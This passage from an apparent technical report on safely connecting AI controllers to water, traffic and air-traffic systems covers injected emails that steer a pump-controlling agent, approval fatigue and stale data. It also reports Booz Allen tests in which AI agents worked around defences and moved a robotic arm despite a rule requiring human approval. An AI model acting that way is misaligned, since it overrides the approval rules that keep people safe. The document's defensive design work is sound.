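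A fence can still protect the pump if the monitor withdraws access to it before the agent reads an email, because no instruction in the email can then command the pump through that agent. But the plan can't use the pump after that point either. A controller that runs every hour would need to start each hour with a fresh session that retains nothing from earlier emails before the monitor restores access. Dongol shows that restoring a tool while the old email is still in the model's context allows the attack to succeed.

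### Keeping messages away from the pump

The tank's owner can apply a stricter rule: a message from outside may inform an operator but may not change the pump. The language model that reads messages gets one tool, which displays text on the operators' screen. The controller no longer receives its output. Instead, it receives a list of planned closures that operators enter in a form, so its rule becomes

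P = π(R, forecast, price, closures).

For a given set of readings, forecasts, prices and closures, the pump now behaves in the same way whatever the messages contain. The owner also has to decide who may fill in each field:

| Field | Who or what may set it | What an outside email may do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pump rate | The controller or an operator, within the monitor's limits | Nothing |
| Closure times | An operator | Appear next to the form as a suggestion |
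| Sensor correction | Maintenance staff, after measuring the water | Prompt a measurement |
| Note in the shift log | Anyone, with the source shown | Supply the text |

This rule causes delays. If a contractor reports at three in the morning that a main has closed, the controller receives that information only after an operator has read the message. The rule fails if the message model can affect the pump in some other way.

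### False values in permitted actions

None of these checks can verify that a permitted value is true. Chepuri and Srivastava point out that a label, like a digital signature, shows only where a value came from. Shi and colleagues likewise exclude attacks that use only the permissions a task needs.

Suppose a contractor's email contains no instruction but says that the main supplying the tank will close for two hours, when the work will actually take five. An operator copies the two hours into the form, as the rules allow. By the same calculation as for a pump failure, the tank needs 200 + 2 × 120 = 440 cubic metres to last two hours at the highest demand, so the controller makes sure it holds that much when the main closes. A five-hour closure needs 800 cubic metres. At the highest demand, the volume falls below 200 after two hours, and the tank is empty after three hours and 40 minutes.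 The runtime monitor will signal for more pumping, but no water can reach the pump. Every program and person followed the rules, and an honest mistake by the contractor would have the same result.

The operator can reduce the harm from such errors by limiting how much the system relies on the number. If contractors may close the main for at most five hours, the controller can store 800 cubic metres before every closure, regardless of the duration given in the email. That again leaves less room to use cheap electricity. The operator could also ring the contractor to check, using a phone number from the waterworks' own records, since an attacker could have put a false one in the email.

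### Approving exact commands

Many systems ask a person to approve actions that depend on outside content, and the protection this gives depends on what exactly the person approves. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, and the monitor then allows the agent to send one message. An injected instruction makes the agent send private data first, which uses up the permission, so the monitor blocks the user's reply. If the approval covers only the exact text of the reply, the monitor blocks the injected message instead. An attacker who can observe the timing may still learn something, but this matters less when the system controls a pump.

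At the waterworks, an operator should therefore approve "pump 70 cubic metres between 14:00 and 15:00" instead of "change the pump rate". The approval should expire at 15:00, and the runtime monitor should still check the command when it runs, because the tank may have filled up since the operator agreed.

The request also has to show reliable information. If a language model explains why the pump should run faster, a false statement in an email can end up in the explanation. Ordinary software should display the command, the source of each value and the current sensor reading, and keep the model's explanation separate.

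Approving all 8,760 commands the controller issues each year would take 73 hours at 30 seconds each. Since almost every request would be harmless, operators would soon approve them out of habit. Narisetty and colleagues call this approval fatigue, and note that an attacker can also target the operator's judgement. If only commands that result from outside messages needed approval, and there were two a week, approvals would take about 50 minutes a year, and each request would be unusual enough to get some attention.

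An operator may also be asleep, busy or cut off from the network when a request arrives, so each request needs a deadline and a safe default. If nobody answers in time, the tank's controller can keep running without the requested change, within the limits the runtime monitor already enforces.

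## Late, missing and shared data

Correct data can cause harm even when no attacker is involved. A reading may arrive too late or not at all, and a tank keeps filling or emptying while its controller waits. Thousands of machines may also act on the same message at the same moment.

### The age of a reading

Latency is the time a reading takes to reach the controller. Age of information is the time since the sensor took the newest reading that the controller has. At time t it is

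age(t) = t − u(t),

where u(t) is when the sensor took that reading. Suppose the sensor measures the tank every hour and each reading takes ten minutes to arrive. The latency is always ten minutes, but the age climbs from 10 minutes when a reading arrives to 70 minutes just before the next one. If the link then fails, no new reading arrives whose latency the controller could measure, while the age grows by an hour every hour. A controller that checks only latency can therefore miss a lost link.

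How old a system's data can safely be depends on how fast its surroundings change. In one second, a car at 72 kilometres an hour moves 20 metres, while the volume in the tank changes by at most 36 litres. Ali and colleagues divide control work by time scale: milliseconds for keeping a machine stable, seconds for supervising its safety and minutes for optimising its plans.

Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports on seven driverless-car companies' answers to a US senator. Network delays between the cars and their remote staff varied from company to company, which suggests that each company decides for itself how much delay is dangerous.

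### Seven hours without a reading

When the level readings stop, the tank's controller still knows how much water it has pumped, but it doesn't know how much the town has used. If the last reading was R, its age is A hours, and the pump has delivered Q cubic metres since then, the volume lies between

R + Q − 120A and R + Q − 20A.

This range is 100A wide, so it grows by 100 cubic metres an hour. The permitted band, from 200 to 900, is 700 wide. After seven hours the range fills the band, and after that no pumping plan can guarantee that the volume is inside it.

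Starting at 550 and pumping 70 an hour reaches this limit exactly. The volume can fall by at most 50 an hour and rise by at most 50 an hour, so after seven hours it lies between 200 and 900. Other starting volumes need other rates. To be safe at the end of the seventh hour, the starting volume plus everything pumped must be at least 200 + 7 × 120 = 1,040, and at most 900 + 7 × 20 = 1,040. The constant rate that achieves this from a volume V is

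(1,040 − V) / 7,

which is about 27 at a volume of 850.

An inaccurate last reading shortens the limit. If it could be wrong by 50 cubic metres either way, the range starts 100 wide, and six hours remain. Knowing more about demand lengthens the limit. If the town never uses more than 60 cubic metres an hour at night, the range grows by only 40 an hour, which would allow 17.5 hours if the night lasted that long. Flow meters accurate to 1 percent could extend the limit to about ten days, but only if their readings still arrive. If the meters share the level sensor's radio link, their readings will go missing at the same time as the sensor's.

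### Detecting old data

Each reading should carry the time of measurement and a sequence number. Some network devices repeat the last value they received when a sensor goes silent. If the device adds its own time to each copy, a reading from six hours ago looks new, so the sensor itself should add the time. The clocks must also agree, because if the sensor's clock is an hour fast, every reading seems an hour newer than it is.

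A watchdog timer detects when readings stop arriving. It restarts whenever a new reading arrives and raises an alarm if it runs out. Suppose the sensor reports every minute, the link loses 1 percent of readings at random, and the alarm sounds after three missing readings in a row. Random losses would then cause a false alarm about once every two years. Waiting three minutes adds only 5 cubic metres to the range of possible volumes in the tank. Real radio links tend to lose several messages in a row, which would make false alarms more frequent.

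### Choosing a fallback

The right fallback depends on which input is missing. Without the forecast or the price, the tank can run indefinitely on the fixed pumping rule, which needs only the level, although the electricity may cost more. Losing the level reading is more serious because the fixed rule depends on it. The table shows how long the tank is certain to stay in range without that reading, starting from a level of 550.

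| Response | Pump rate | Time guaranteed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hold the last command, if it was full pumping | 150 | 2 hours 41 minutes |
| Stop the pump | 0 | 2 hours 55 minutes |
| Switch to the seven-hour plan | 70 | 7 hours |
| Have a person measure the water and reset the plan | (1,040 − V) / 7 | 7 hours from each measurement |

Most gaps are short, so the controller can reasonably hold the last command for a few minutes. After three minutes it could switch to the seven-hour plan and call an engineer. But if the break is between the controller and the pump, the new command won't reach the pump, so the pump's local controller needs to store the plan in advance and start it without a new command.

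A local float switch, wired directly to the pump, could do even better by cutting the power when the water reaches 900 and restoring it when the level drops a little. The pump could then run at 120 cubic metres an hour, the most the town can use, so the level would never fall far below where it started, and the switch would prevent an overflow. The seven-hour limit would no longer apply if the float worked and, unlike the backup sensors at Taum Sauk, sat at the right height.

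Handing over to a person takes time, and the person needs the right information. A screen that shows "550" without the reading's age could mislead an operator into thinking the tank is half full now. It should show the age, the range of possible volumes and the time left. If the link to the site is down, somebody also has to drive there. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, guidance from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and partner agencies, advises owners to ask, before connecting a system, whether it could run manually if the link failed and whether staff have a clear, tested procedure for doing so. It also advises them to ask whether an outage in a business system could shut down a physical process.

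### When stopping causes harm

A car that stops as a fallback can block a road. Some of Waymo's cars did so during San Francisco's power cut on 20 December 2025, while waiting for remote staff to answer. Waymo (2026) gave its regulator a more detailed account the following month. Some traffic signals were dark by noon but caused the cars no notable trouble at first. At about 5 pm, the cars' requests to remote staff rose far above their usual level and answers slowed. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and told its cars to park or return to their depots.

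Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that counted as needing outside help. More than 96 percent of these stops ended when the car drove on by itself. Waymo points out that not all of the stops happened at dark signals and some were due to congestion or other drivers, so the total does not measure how much traffic the cars held up. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, says over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this figure probably counts stops rather than cars. SFCTA also reports that people had to retrieve cars manually at least 63 times.

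According to *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), a stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a fire engine on its way to a fire. Firefighters at the burning substation that had caused the power cut had to move a third car to make room for more crews. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one of them spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Reports of problems with driverless cars peaked between 6 and 8 pm, when Waymo had already suspended new rides but still had cars on the road.

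SFMTA says the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the power cut, and that most of the day's emergency calls had nothing to do with driverless cars. Even so, the ambulance delay is direct evidence that waiting for permission can be more dangerous than it looks from inside the car. With a better fallback, a car that got no answer within a set time would pull over somewhere harmless without needing the remote link.

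Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. It can also mark an area as being without power, so that cars there ask for help less often. This helps only if the message reaches the cars, and this power cut also disrupted cellular networks. According to SFCTA, Waymo said at a city hearing in March 2026 that it had given its hotline staff more training and created a system for handling the most urgent problems first.

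California's regulators do not appear to have published a finding on the stoppages. In *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff at the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) approved an expansion of Waymo's service in August, after asking how the company would protect riders during major disruptions. San Diego's transit agency had cited the power cut in its objection, but the staff replied that safe driving on public roads was a matter for the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

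The DMV adopted new rules for all driverless-car companies in April 2026. KTVU's *Autonomous vehicles will start getting traffic tickets on California streets* reports that companies must answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds and clear their cars from an active emergency zone within two minutes of an order. *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (Kelety, 2026) reports that the DMV banned Waymo's cars from freeways in November after recent incidents. The ban is separate from the power cut.

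### One flight plan, two failures

A common-cause failure can disable a backup along with the system it replaces. On 28 August 2023, a single flight plan stopped both the main and the backup computers that processed flight plans for NATS, the UK's air traffic control provider. No AI was involved. CAA's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which the UK's aviation regulator commissioned, explains the sequence:

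1. An airline filed a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. It contained the code DVL, for Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
2. The European flight-planning system added extra waypoints, as it normally does, including Deauville in France, whose code is also DVL.
3. The UK software looked for the point where the flight would leave UK airspace. It rejected two candidates because the airline's original plan did not include them, then tried Deauville.
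4. It found DVL in the original plan and accepted it, but that entry referred to Devil's Lake. The flight now seemed to leave UK airspace long before entering it.
5. The main computer disconnected itself so that it would not send corrupt data to air traffic controllers.
6. The backup took over, received the same plan, reached the same result and disconnected itself too.

All this took about 20 seconds. The two computers were in separate rooms, with separate power supplies and data feeds, but they ran the same software on the same type of hardware. The design required the software to handle duplicate waypoint codes, but the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, left the necessary logic out of the program.

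The system had already processed more than 15 million flight plans successfully. That record is still compatible, by the 3/n rule, with one failure in every 5 million plans, or about one every 260 days at the busy rate of 800 plans an hour.

### Why a second copy adds little

Suppose two computers each fail once in 10,000 hours. If their failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. Now suppose that a share β of each computer's failures comes from a cause that affects both. The chance that both fail in a given hour becomes

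P(both fail) ≈ βp + (1 − β)²p²,

where p is the failure rate of one computer. With β = 0.1, this is about once in 100,000 hours, a thousand times as often as before. When identical software fails because of its input, β is close to 1, and a second copy gives almost no protection.

NATS and Frequentis Comsoft told the review that the backup was mainly for hardware failures. NATS uses different software in its most safety-critical backups, such as those for radar and radio, but said that different software for other backups was expensive to develop and test. Neither company knew of another air traffic provider that used different software in its backup for flight plans.

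Another option is to set aside the message that caused the failure and continue with the rest. NATS argued that the software couldn't tell whether one plan or many were faulty, and Frequentis Comsoft said that losing a message could corrupt later updates. The reviewers accepted that stopping had kept bad data away from controllers, but thought the system should have isolated the plan. Their view is persuasive because the main computer had failed on that plan moments earlier, which was a useful clue for the backup.

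The tank's fixed rule is a better backup in this respect because it doesn't read the forecast. A badly formatted forecast that crashes the learned controller cannot also crash the rule. Both still depend on the level sensor, so a sensor fault could make both fail.

### Manual work and ageing data

After the failure, NATS staff could still enter flight plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour. Air traffic controllers had already processed flight data for the next four hours, but it became less accurate as aircraft changed route, speed or height. Staff therefore gave priority to updating the data for aircraft already in the air. NATS estimated that after about two hours changes would come too fast for staff to keep up, so in practice the four-hour store of data allowed only about two hours without restrictions on flights.

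Restrictions began at 11:00 with a limit of 360 flights an hour. The limit fell to 60 at 12:20 and to 30 at 13:00. It applied only to departures from Europe and neighbouring regions, and could not hold back aircraft already on their way. The fallback was safe, with no safety incidents reported as a direct result, but the failure disrupted more than 700,000 people and cost an estimated £75 million to £100 million.

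NATS calculated that matching 80 percent of the automatic system's capacity by hand would take about 200 more staff, cost £10.75 million a year and lead to more typing errors. The reviewers agreed that a full manual replacement was not justified, but recommended looking for smaller improvements.

Finding the right expert also took time. The failure happened on a public holiday, and the engineer on call needed an hour and a half to reach the site after remote attempts failed. NATS did not ask its most specialised engineers for help until more than three hours after the failure, or the manufacturer until more than four. The manufacturer estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes. The tank could stay in range through a delay like that on the seven-hour plan. If the pump had been stopped or kept at full rate, the tank might already have been out of range.

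### Rejoining safely

The UK failure lasted longer because reconnecting the flight plan processing system made it fail again. The system that delivered flight plans removed a message from its queue only after receiving confirmation that it had been processed. The faulty plan never produced a confirmation, so it stayed at the front of the queue. Every time engineers restored the connection, it arrived first and shut down the processing system. Both systems were working as designed, but few people understood how they worked together. The cycle ended when the manufacturer's engineers advised moving the plan to a separate queue.

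When a connection returns, it can also deliver a backlog of old data. Suppose the tank's link comes back after five hours and delivers 300 stored readings. If the controller treated each one as current, it would respond to levels from hours ago. It should sort them by measurement time and act only on the newest.

The newest reading then needs to be checked. If the tank was at 550 when the link failed and has received 70 cubic metres an hour since, the volume must be between 300 and 800. A reading of 850 would mean that the sensor, the pump or the demand had not behaved as assumed, so the operator should keep the fallback running and investigate. If the reading is plausible, the controller can wait for several more that agree before taking over again. A short wait also stops the controller from switching on and off repeatedly when the link keeps failing and recovering.

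### Many sites, one signal

A fault in one shared component can stop many machines, but machines that all work correctly can also cause trouble by reacting in the same way. This is a correlated response. Suppose 10,000 sites each have a 50-kilowatt pump and all start pumping when the same price feed drops below 50 euros. Demand rises by

10,000 × 50 kilowatts = 500 megawatts,

about the output of a medium-sized gas power station. Every site is within its own limits, and no site's monitor has any information about the others.

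If the pumps started independently and each ran a quarter of the time, their total demand would average 125 megawatts and rarely differ from that by more than 7 megawatts. Independent variations mostly cancel out, so with n pumps, the variation in total demand grows with √n. When all the pumps follow one signal, their variations add up and the total variation grows with n, but testing a single site cannot reveal this difference.

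An incorrect price could also start every pump at once. This would happen during an outage at the price service if the software treats a missing price as zero. A power cut could have a similar effect, because thousands of half-empty tanks would need filling at the same time when the power returned.

The simplest defence is a random delay at each site. Spreading the starts over 30 minutes limits the increase in demand to about 17 megawatts a minute, which gives the grid operator time to respond. If each pump needs to run for only one hour and cheap electricity lasts five hours, spreading the starts over the first four hours keeps total demand near 125 megawatts. Random delays need no communication between sites, but they work only if most vendors use them.

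San Francisco's power cut caused a correlated response of this kind, in which the shared resource was remote staff instead of generators. Each car's request for confirmation was a reasonable precaution, but hundreds of cars faced dark signals on the same evening. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 remote assistants were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. That can be enough when cars need help at different times.

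A small rise in requests can quickly make the 70 assistants too few. Suppose each takes 30 seconds to answer a request, so that together they can answer 140 a minute. At 130 requests a minute, few cars wait long. At 150, about 15 percent more, the queue grows by ten cars a minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and a new request takes more than two minutes to reach an assistant, long enough for a stopped car to block a junction.

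Stopped cars can then obstruct each other. A post by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society notes that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. This is difficult if the remote-assistance system treats every car as a separate case. More assistants would let the fleet handle a larger surge of requests, but Waymo's marking of power-cut areas should help more, because it reduces the number of cars sending the same request at once.

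## Security conditions to meet before connecting

The tank's runtime monitor keeps the volume between 200 and 900 cubic metres as long as the level reading is roughly right and the monitor runs the program that engineers verified. An intruder could corrupt the reading or change the program, so the tank's safety case has to include evidence about security. In their December 2025 guidance on AI in operational technology, CISA and its partner agencies warn that attackers can manipulate an AI system's data, model or software to get around safety measures.

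The monitor's upper limit on the pump is 920 − V, where V is the volume in the tank. If an intruder changes the 920 in its settings to 1,070, the monitor allows full pumping at a volume of 900, where it should allow only 20, and the tank can reach 1,030 within the hour. The engineers' proof is still correct for the original program, but the site no longer runs that program.

A safety claim that assumes an unaltered input is only as strong as the protection of that input, which must cover every route to it. An intruder might reach the level reading through the sensor's radio link, the device that relays its messages, an engineer's laptop or the vendor's remote account. The intruder needs only one of these, so a better password on the remote account does little good if the laptop carries a virus. Removing a route is often more reliable than guarding it. For example, a cable from the sensor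 to the monitor, inside a locked building, replaces both the radio link and the relay.

### AI-assisted attacks on industrial equipment

In August 2026, five US agencies warned of an active threat to Siemens S7 controllers, small industrial computers that run pumps, valves and production lines. NSA's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026) reports that attackers were using AI to write attack programs and lists water among the most targeted sectors. The agencies think the attackers were probably studying sites and preparing to disrupt them. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS Operators Warned of AI-Driven Attacks on Siemens PLCs* (2026) notes that suspected Iranian state-backed hackers had reportedly targeted water systems in several US states shortly before the warning.

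Booz Allen, a US consulting firm that sells security services, tested how far AI models could get in an isolated laboratory with real industrial equipment. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* that the models met every objective in eight scenarios. In one run, a model went from the outer boundary to the control network in just over 16 minutes. Pogorelec (2026) adds in *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* that a model took control of a robotic arm and moved it, though the rules required human approval before any physical action. Defences slowed the models or flagged unusual activity, but the models often found another way. A skilled engineer could have done most of what the models did, but much more slowly.

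These tests show that such attacks are possible, but not how often a particular site's defences would hold. For the tank, the speed of an attack matters most. An intruder who took over the pump itself while the tank held 890 cubic metres and demand was at its lowest could push the volume past the 900 limit in about five minutes. With the 16 minutes added, the total is about 21 minutes, well under the hour between the controller's decisions.

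*How AI Is Transforming OT Security, Critical Infrastructure Threats* (Alspach, 2026) quotes experts who say defenders can use AI too. But Benny Czarny, who runs the security firm OPSWAT, told Infosecurity Magazine that the main lesson is to stop giving attackers a path to critical systems. Most of the conditions below have the same aim.

### A documented need for the connection

In the January 2026 guidance on OT connectivity, NCSC and its partners advise owners to write a business case before design work starts. It should set out what the connection is for, what benefits it would bring, what harm an intruder could do through it, and which outside services the plant would depend on. A named senior person has to accept the risk. The agencies also suggest setting risk limits at this stage so the owner can check later decisions against them.

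The exercise can change the decision. Moving the tank's daily megawatt-hour of pumping from hours when power costs 120 euros to hours when it costs 40 saves 80 euros a day, or 29,200 a year. If the cheap hours fall at night on 330 days of the year, a simple timer would save 26,400 euros of that. A live price feed would then add only 2,800 euros a year, though a vendor might present the full 29,200 as its value.

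A business case prevents unnecessary connections, but it does not make a useful connection safer. Evidence that the owner takes the business case seriously would include a review date, numerical risk limits, and at least one proposed connection that the owner rejected.

### An inventory of data flows

Operators can't protect a route they don't know about. NCSC gives the example of a plant with an unsecured radio link that does not appear on the network diagram. Equipment can also arrive with undocumented components, and CISA notes that some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need an internet connection. According to NSA, owners who rely on contractors with remote access may not realise that their controllers are exposed.

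The tank's owner should therefore compare the list of data flows with what the network actually carries. The owner can record all traffic for a month and look for anything not on the list, and can also scan the site's internet addresses from outside, as an attacker would. Neither test would find a modem that the pump's maker switches on once a year, so somebody also has to open the cabinets and look. The list goes out of date whenever the site changes, so the owner has to repeat these checks after each change.

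### Zones and conduits

IEC 62443, a series of international standards for industrial security, includes a model for dividing up a network. A zone is a group of equipment with similar security needs, and a conduit is a controlled path between zones. The tank's site could have four zones:

- **Protection:** the level sensor, the runtime monitor and the pump's local controller.
- **Control:** the learned controller and the operators' control screen.
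- **Exchange:** the only computers that communicate with the outside world. Network engineers call this a demilitarised zone, or DMZ.
- **Office:** email, billing and the language model that reads contractors' messages.

If the site has 20 devices on a single shared network, each can contact the 19 others, which makes 380 possible paths. Dividing the devices into four zones of five, with three conduits that each let one device send data to one device in another zone, reduces this to 83. The NCSC recommends dividing zones further where possible, so that a sensor, for example, can communicate only with its own controller.

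Zones make it harder for an intruder to get from an office computer to the pump. According to Pogorelec, a single gateway in Booz Allen's laboratory had open sessions with 14 industrial devices, so control of the gateway gave access to all of them.

A conduit still carries whatever its rules allow, including a false forecast. An engineer can test the zones by trying all 300 paths between devices in different zones, of which exactly three should succeed.

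### Bringing a live feed in

CISA and its partners favour designs that push data out of the plant's network for AI systems to use, without giving those systems lasting access to the network. This works well for an AI system that predicts when a pump will need repair, because a person can read the prediction and act on it. But the tank's controller needs a forecast and a price from outside, which a design that only sends data out cannot provide.

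A plant can receive outside data without letting outsiders open connections to it. NCSC wants the plant to open all its connections from the inside, so that attackers who search the internet for exposed equipment find nothing to connect to. If a computer at the plant requests a weather forecast, the reply comes back over the connection that the computer opened. But the reply could still be malicious if someone has taken over the weather service.

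A data diode gives a stronger guarantee that data flows only one way, because the restriction is physical and no mistake in its settings can reverse it. An outward diode suits the tank's alarms and records because nothing can return through it. An inward diode doesn't check content, so it would admit the forecast along with anything else the sender included. NCSC also advises against installing one diode in each direction and letting software on the inside process the untrusted data, because this in effect recreates an ordinary two-way connection.

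A workable design for the tank combines an outward diode with a very narrow way in:

1. A computer in the exchange zone opens connections to the weather and price services, checks their identity and downloads the data for the next 24 hours.
2. It reduces the data to 48 numbers: a temperature in whole degrees from 0 to 40 and a price band from 1 to 3 for each hour. It adds the date and a sequence number, and discards everything else.
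3. A small checking device at the edge of the control zone fetches this file once an hour. It rejects any file that has the wrong length, a number out of range or an old date.
4. The learned controller uses the 48 numbers to choose a pump rate, and sends the request to the monitor.
5. The monitor checks the request against the level sensor, which has its own cable. It never receives the forecast or the price.
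6. Level readings, alarms and logs leave through the diode. Head office and the vendor read a copy in the exchange zone.

Operators enter closure times themselves, so the emails need no connection to the controller. An office screen beside the control screen is enough to display them.

If an attacker takes over the price service, the worst possible file makes the controller pump in the expensive hours, which costs 80 euros a day and perhaps adds some wear on the pump. To do more, the attacker would need a flaw in the checking device. A program that reads a fixed list of 48 numbers is short enough for engineers to verify, unlike one that interprets web pages or documents. At sites that face a more serious threat, hardware could check the file's structure. NCSC expects at least this before it counts a design as a "Cross Domain" solution, its term for a risk-managed two-way link between networks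 with different levels of trust.

The owner can test the design by sending hundreds of malformed files and confirming that the checking device rejects them all. Cutting the feed should also do no harm, because the fixed pumping rule takes over if no acceptable file arrives for a day.

### A broker for outside access

The vendor of the learned controller will sometimes need to log in to repair it. NCSC recommends a broker, an intermediary computer in the exchange zone. The vendor connects to the broker, which relays the session to the controller, so the controller is never directly exposed to the internet. Every supplier uses the same broker, so the owner maintains one entry point instead of one for each supplier.

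Staff should open this access only when there is work to do. If the vendor needs two hours a month, it is open for 24 of the year's 8,760 hours, or 0.3 percent. A thief with the vendor's password could not use it the rest of the time. The broker should also require a second proof of identity that a fake login page cannot capture.

The broker doesn't help if an intruder controls the vendor's own computer, because the intruder then connects through a genuine session at the agreed time. The broker is also an attractive target. For both reasons, the vendor's session should reach the learned controller but not the monitor. To show that the condition is met, the owner should be able to match every recorded session to a repair job, and a test login outside the agreed hours should fail.

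### Authenticated sources and message checks

Authentication prevents an intruder from forging or altering messages undetected, although a correctly signed message can still be false. NCSC considers authentication and integrity essential inside a plant because they limit an attacker's ability to send malicious traffic. Encryption is also critical at the boundary with other networks, since an eavesdropper could learn how to disrupt the plant.

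The agencies want message checks to define what is acceptable and reject everything else, as the tank's 48-number format does. If a field contains encoded data, the check should decode it and examine the contents, because a harmless-looking string of letters can contain a command.

Encryption can interfere with these checks because a firewall can't inspect a message it can't read. Some designs therefore decrypt messages at the firewall, but anyone who takes over that firewall can then read the traffic and possibly change it. Some equipment is too old or too time-critical for cryptography. In such cases, NCSC asks for a written justification and other protections, such as the level sensor's separate cable.

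An engineer can test authentication by sending the controller four messages: one with an altered value, one signed with the wrong key, a copy of one sent the day before, and one that is genuine. The controller should accept only the genuine message. The copy has a valid signature, so the controller can detect that it is old only by checking its date or sequence number.

### Cryptography that the owner can replace

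A digital signature relies on a mathematical problem that nobody can solve in a reasonable time without the secret key. A level sensor installed in 2027 might stay in use for 25 years, so its signatures would have to resist forgery until 2052.

Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that each company, while testing unreleased models, had discovered flaws in some of the cryptographic methods used to keep the internet secure. The flaws are mathematical, so fixing a programming error in one product will not remove them. They do not affect NIST's newer post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics and are designed to resist quantum computers. The companies said there was no immediate threat to the public. They did not name the affected algorithms, so a plant owner cannot yet check whether a particular sensor uses one.

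The owner can replace signatures later than encryption, provided that the new signatures are in place before anybody can forge the existing ones. Someone can copy an encrypted file today and decrypt it in ten years, when it may still be sensitive. But if someone in ten years forges a signature on today's level reading, the controller will reject the reading as old.

Software updates make that deadline strict. A sensor accepts new software if the signature is valid. Once attackers can forge the old signature, the sensor can't distinguish their updates from the owner's, so the owner can no longer safely replace the algorithm over the network and has to send someone to every device. A water company with 400 sensors and a team that can handle two a week would need 200 weeks, or almost four years. Anthropic and OpenAI have moved the deadline for switching their own systems from several years away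 to the first half of 2027, but much of their equipment is in data centres, where it is easier to reach than sensors on water towers.

The NCSC advises owners to choose equipment with "crypto agility", the ability to change cryptographic algorithms during its lifetime. This requires spare memory and communication capacity. ML-DSA, one of the post-quantum signature standards, produces signatures of at least 2,420 bytes, compared with 64 bytes for some widely used older methods. On a radio link that carries 1,000 bytes a second, each signature would take more than two seconds to send. That delay is acceptable for a tank that reports every minute but far too long for a machine that needs a reading every few milliseconds.

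Before buying, the owner should ask the vendor to change the algorithm on a working device and then change it back. This test is more useful than a promise that the current algorithm is safe, because nobody can be sure that even the new standards will remain secure until 2052.

### Least privilege

Least privilege applies to people, sensors, screens and maintenance accounts as well as to AI agents. The tank's learned controller may only request a pump rate, and may not change the monitor's limits. NCSC suggests that owners may want to allow changes to critical security controls only from equipment on site. An engineer would then have to be at the monitor to change the 920 in its formula.

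The computer used to manage a system has to be at least as trustworthy as the system. If an engineer sets the monitor's limits from a laptop that also receives email, anyone who infects the laptop can change those limits too.

Least privilege limits what a hijacked account can do, but it can't prevent harm that the account's permissions allow. For example, the learned controller can still pump at an expensive hour. An engineer tests these limits by logging in with each account and trying the actions it should not be able to perform. Comparing the list of accounts with the current staff list often helps too, since people can keep their access after they change jobs. No account should still have its factory password.

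### Logs and alarms

Logging helps staff notice an intruder, though it doesn't stop one. Industrial networks are easier to monitor than office networks because the same few messages repeat all day, so an unusual one stands out. CISA and its partners want the log to identify the AI system separately from people and other machines, so an investigator can tell which of them issued a command.

Staff may switch off some alarms during planned maintenance to avoid false ones, and an intruder who knows the schedule can act then. NCSC therefore advises checking that the work is legitimate and that the alarms come back on afterwards. The tank's outward diode also helps, because an intruder at the site could send false log entries through it but could not delete the copies already stored outside.

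The best evidence that a site can disconnect quickly enough is a timed, staged intrusion. If an alarm takes ten minutes to reach an engineer, who needs another 15 to disconnect the site, the response takes 25 minutes, too slow for an attack like the 16-minute one in Booz Allen's laboratory. The tank's owner could set the alarm to cut the feed and the vendor's access automatically. A false alarm would then do little harm, because the tank can run safely on the fixed rule. In a plant that needs its outside data to stay safe, automatic disconnection could be more dangerous than the intrusion.

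### Updates

Attackers often exploit known flaws that already have a fix. NCSC advises owners to treat products that no longer receive security updates as untrusted, and never to use them as security controls. A newer device has much the same weakness if its owner decides not to update it.

Updates are also external inputs. A faulty update can stop a plant, and an infected laptop can spread malware while an engineer uses it to install a genuine one. Engineers verify a particular version of each program, so any change to the monitor means repeating at least part of that work.

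The zones let the tank's owner handle updates to these programs differently. Computers in the exchange zone need prompt updates because they are exposed to the internet, and they can restart at any time without affecting the pump. The vendor can update the learned controller every few months, after trying the new version on test equipment, because the monitor's guarantee does not depend on the controller. The monitor should change rarely, and never as part of an update to the controller.

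Installing updates promptly closes known flaws but not those that only an attacker has found. The owner should keep a list of every version in use, with the date of its last test, and should have rolled back to an earlier version at least once to confirm that the rollback works.

### A rehearsed isolation plan

An owner may need to disconnect a site because of an intrusion there or at a supplier. NCSC describes three ways to do this. The owner can cut every outside connection, which may be the only option on an undivided network. If the network is better separated, the owner can cut a single service, such as one vendor's access. The third way is to cut everything except flows that hardware restricts to one direction.

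The third option suits the tank. Staff would cut the feed and the broker but keep the outward diode, so head office would still receive the level and any alarms. The fixed rule would run the pump, and the electricity might cost more.

The isolation plan also has to list the data flows that would be dangerous to lose, because cutting them could cause the accident the plan is meant to prevent. For example, if the level sensor sent its readings by radio through the exchange zone, disconnecting that zone would leave the monitor without a reading, and after seven hours no pumping plan could guarantee a safe volume.

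Disconnecting stops an intruder from sending new commands, but a malicious program already in the control zone keeps running. The monitor still limits what such a program can do to the pump, as long as the intruder has not reached the protection zone. Staff may also need the vendor's help, so the contract should require the vendor to send someone to the site when remote access is off.

A written plan is weak evidence until someone has tried it. The tank's owner could disconnect the site for 24 hours once each season and record how long disconnecting took, what stopped working and whether the level stayed in range. A company with many sites also has to check that it can isolate them all at once. If one vendor serves ten tanks and its systems are compromised, three engineers driving from tank to tank may not disconnect them fast enough.

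### What isolation gives up

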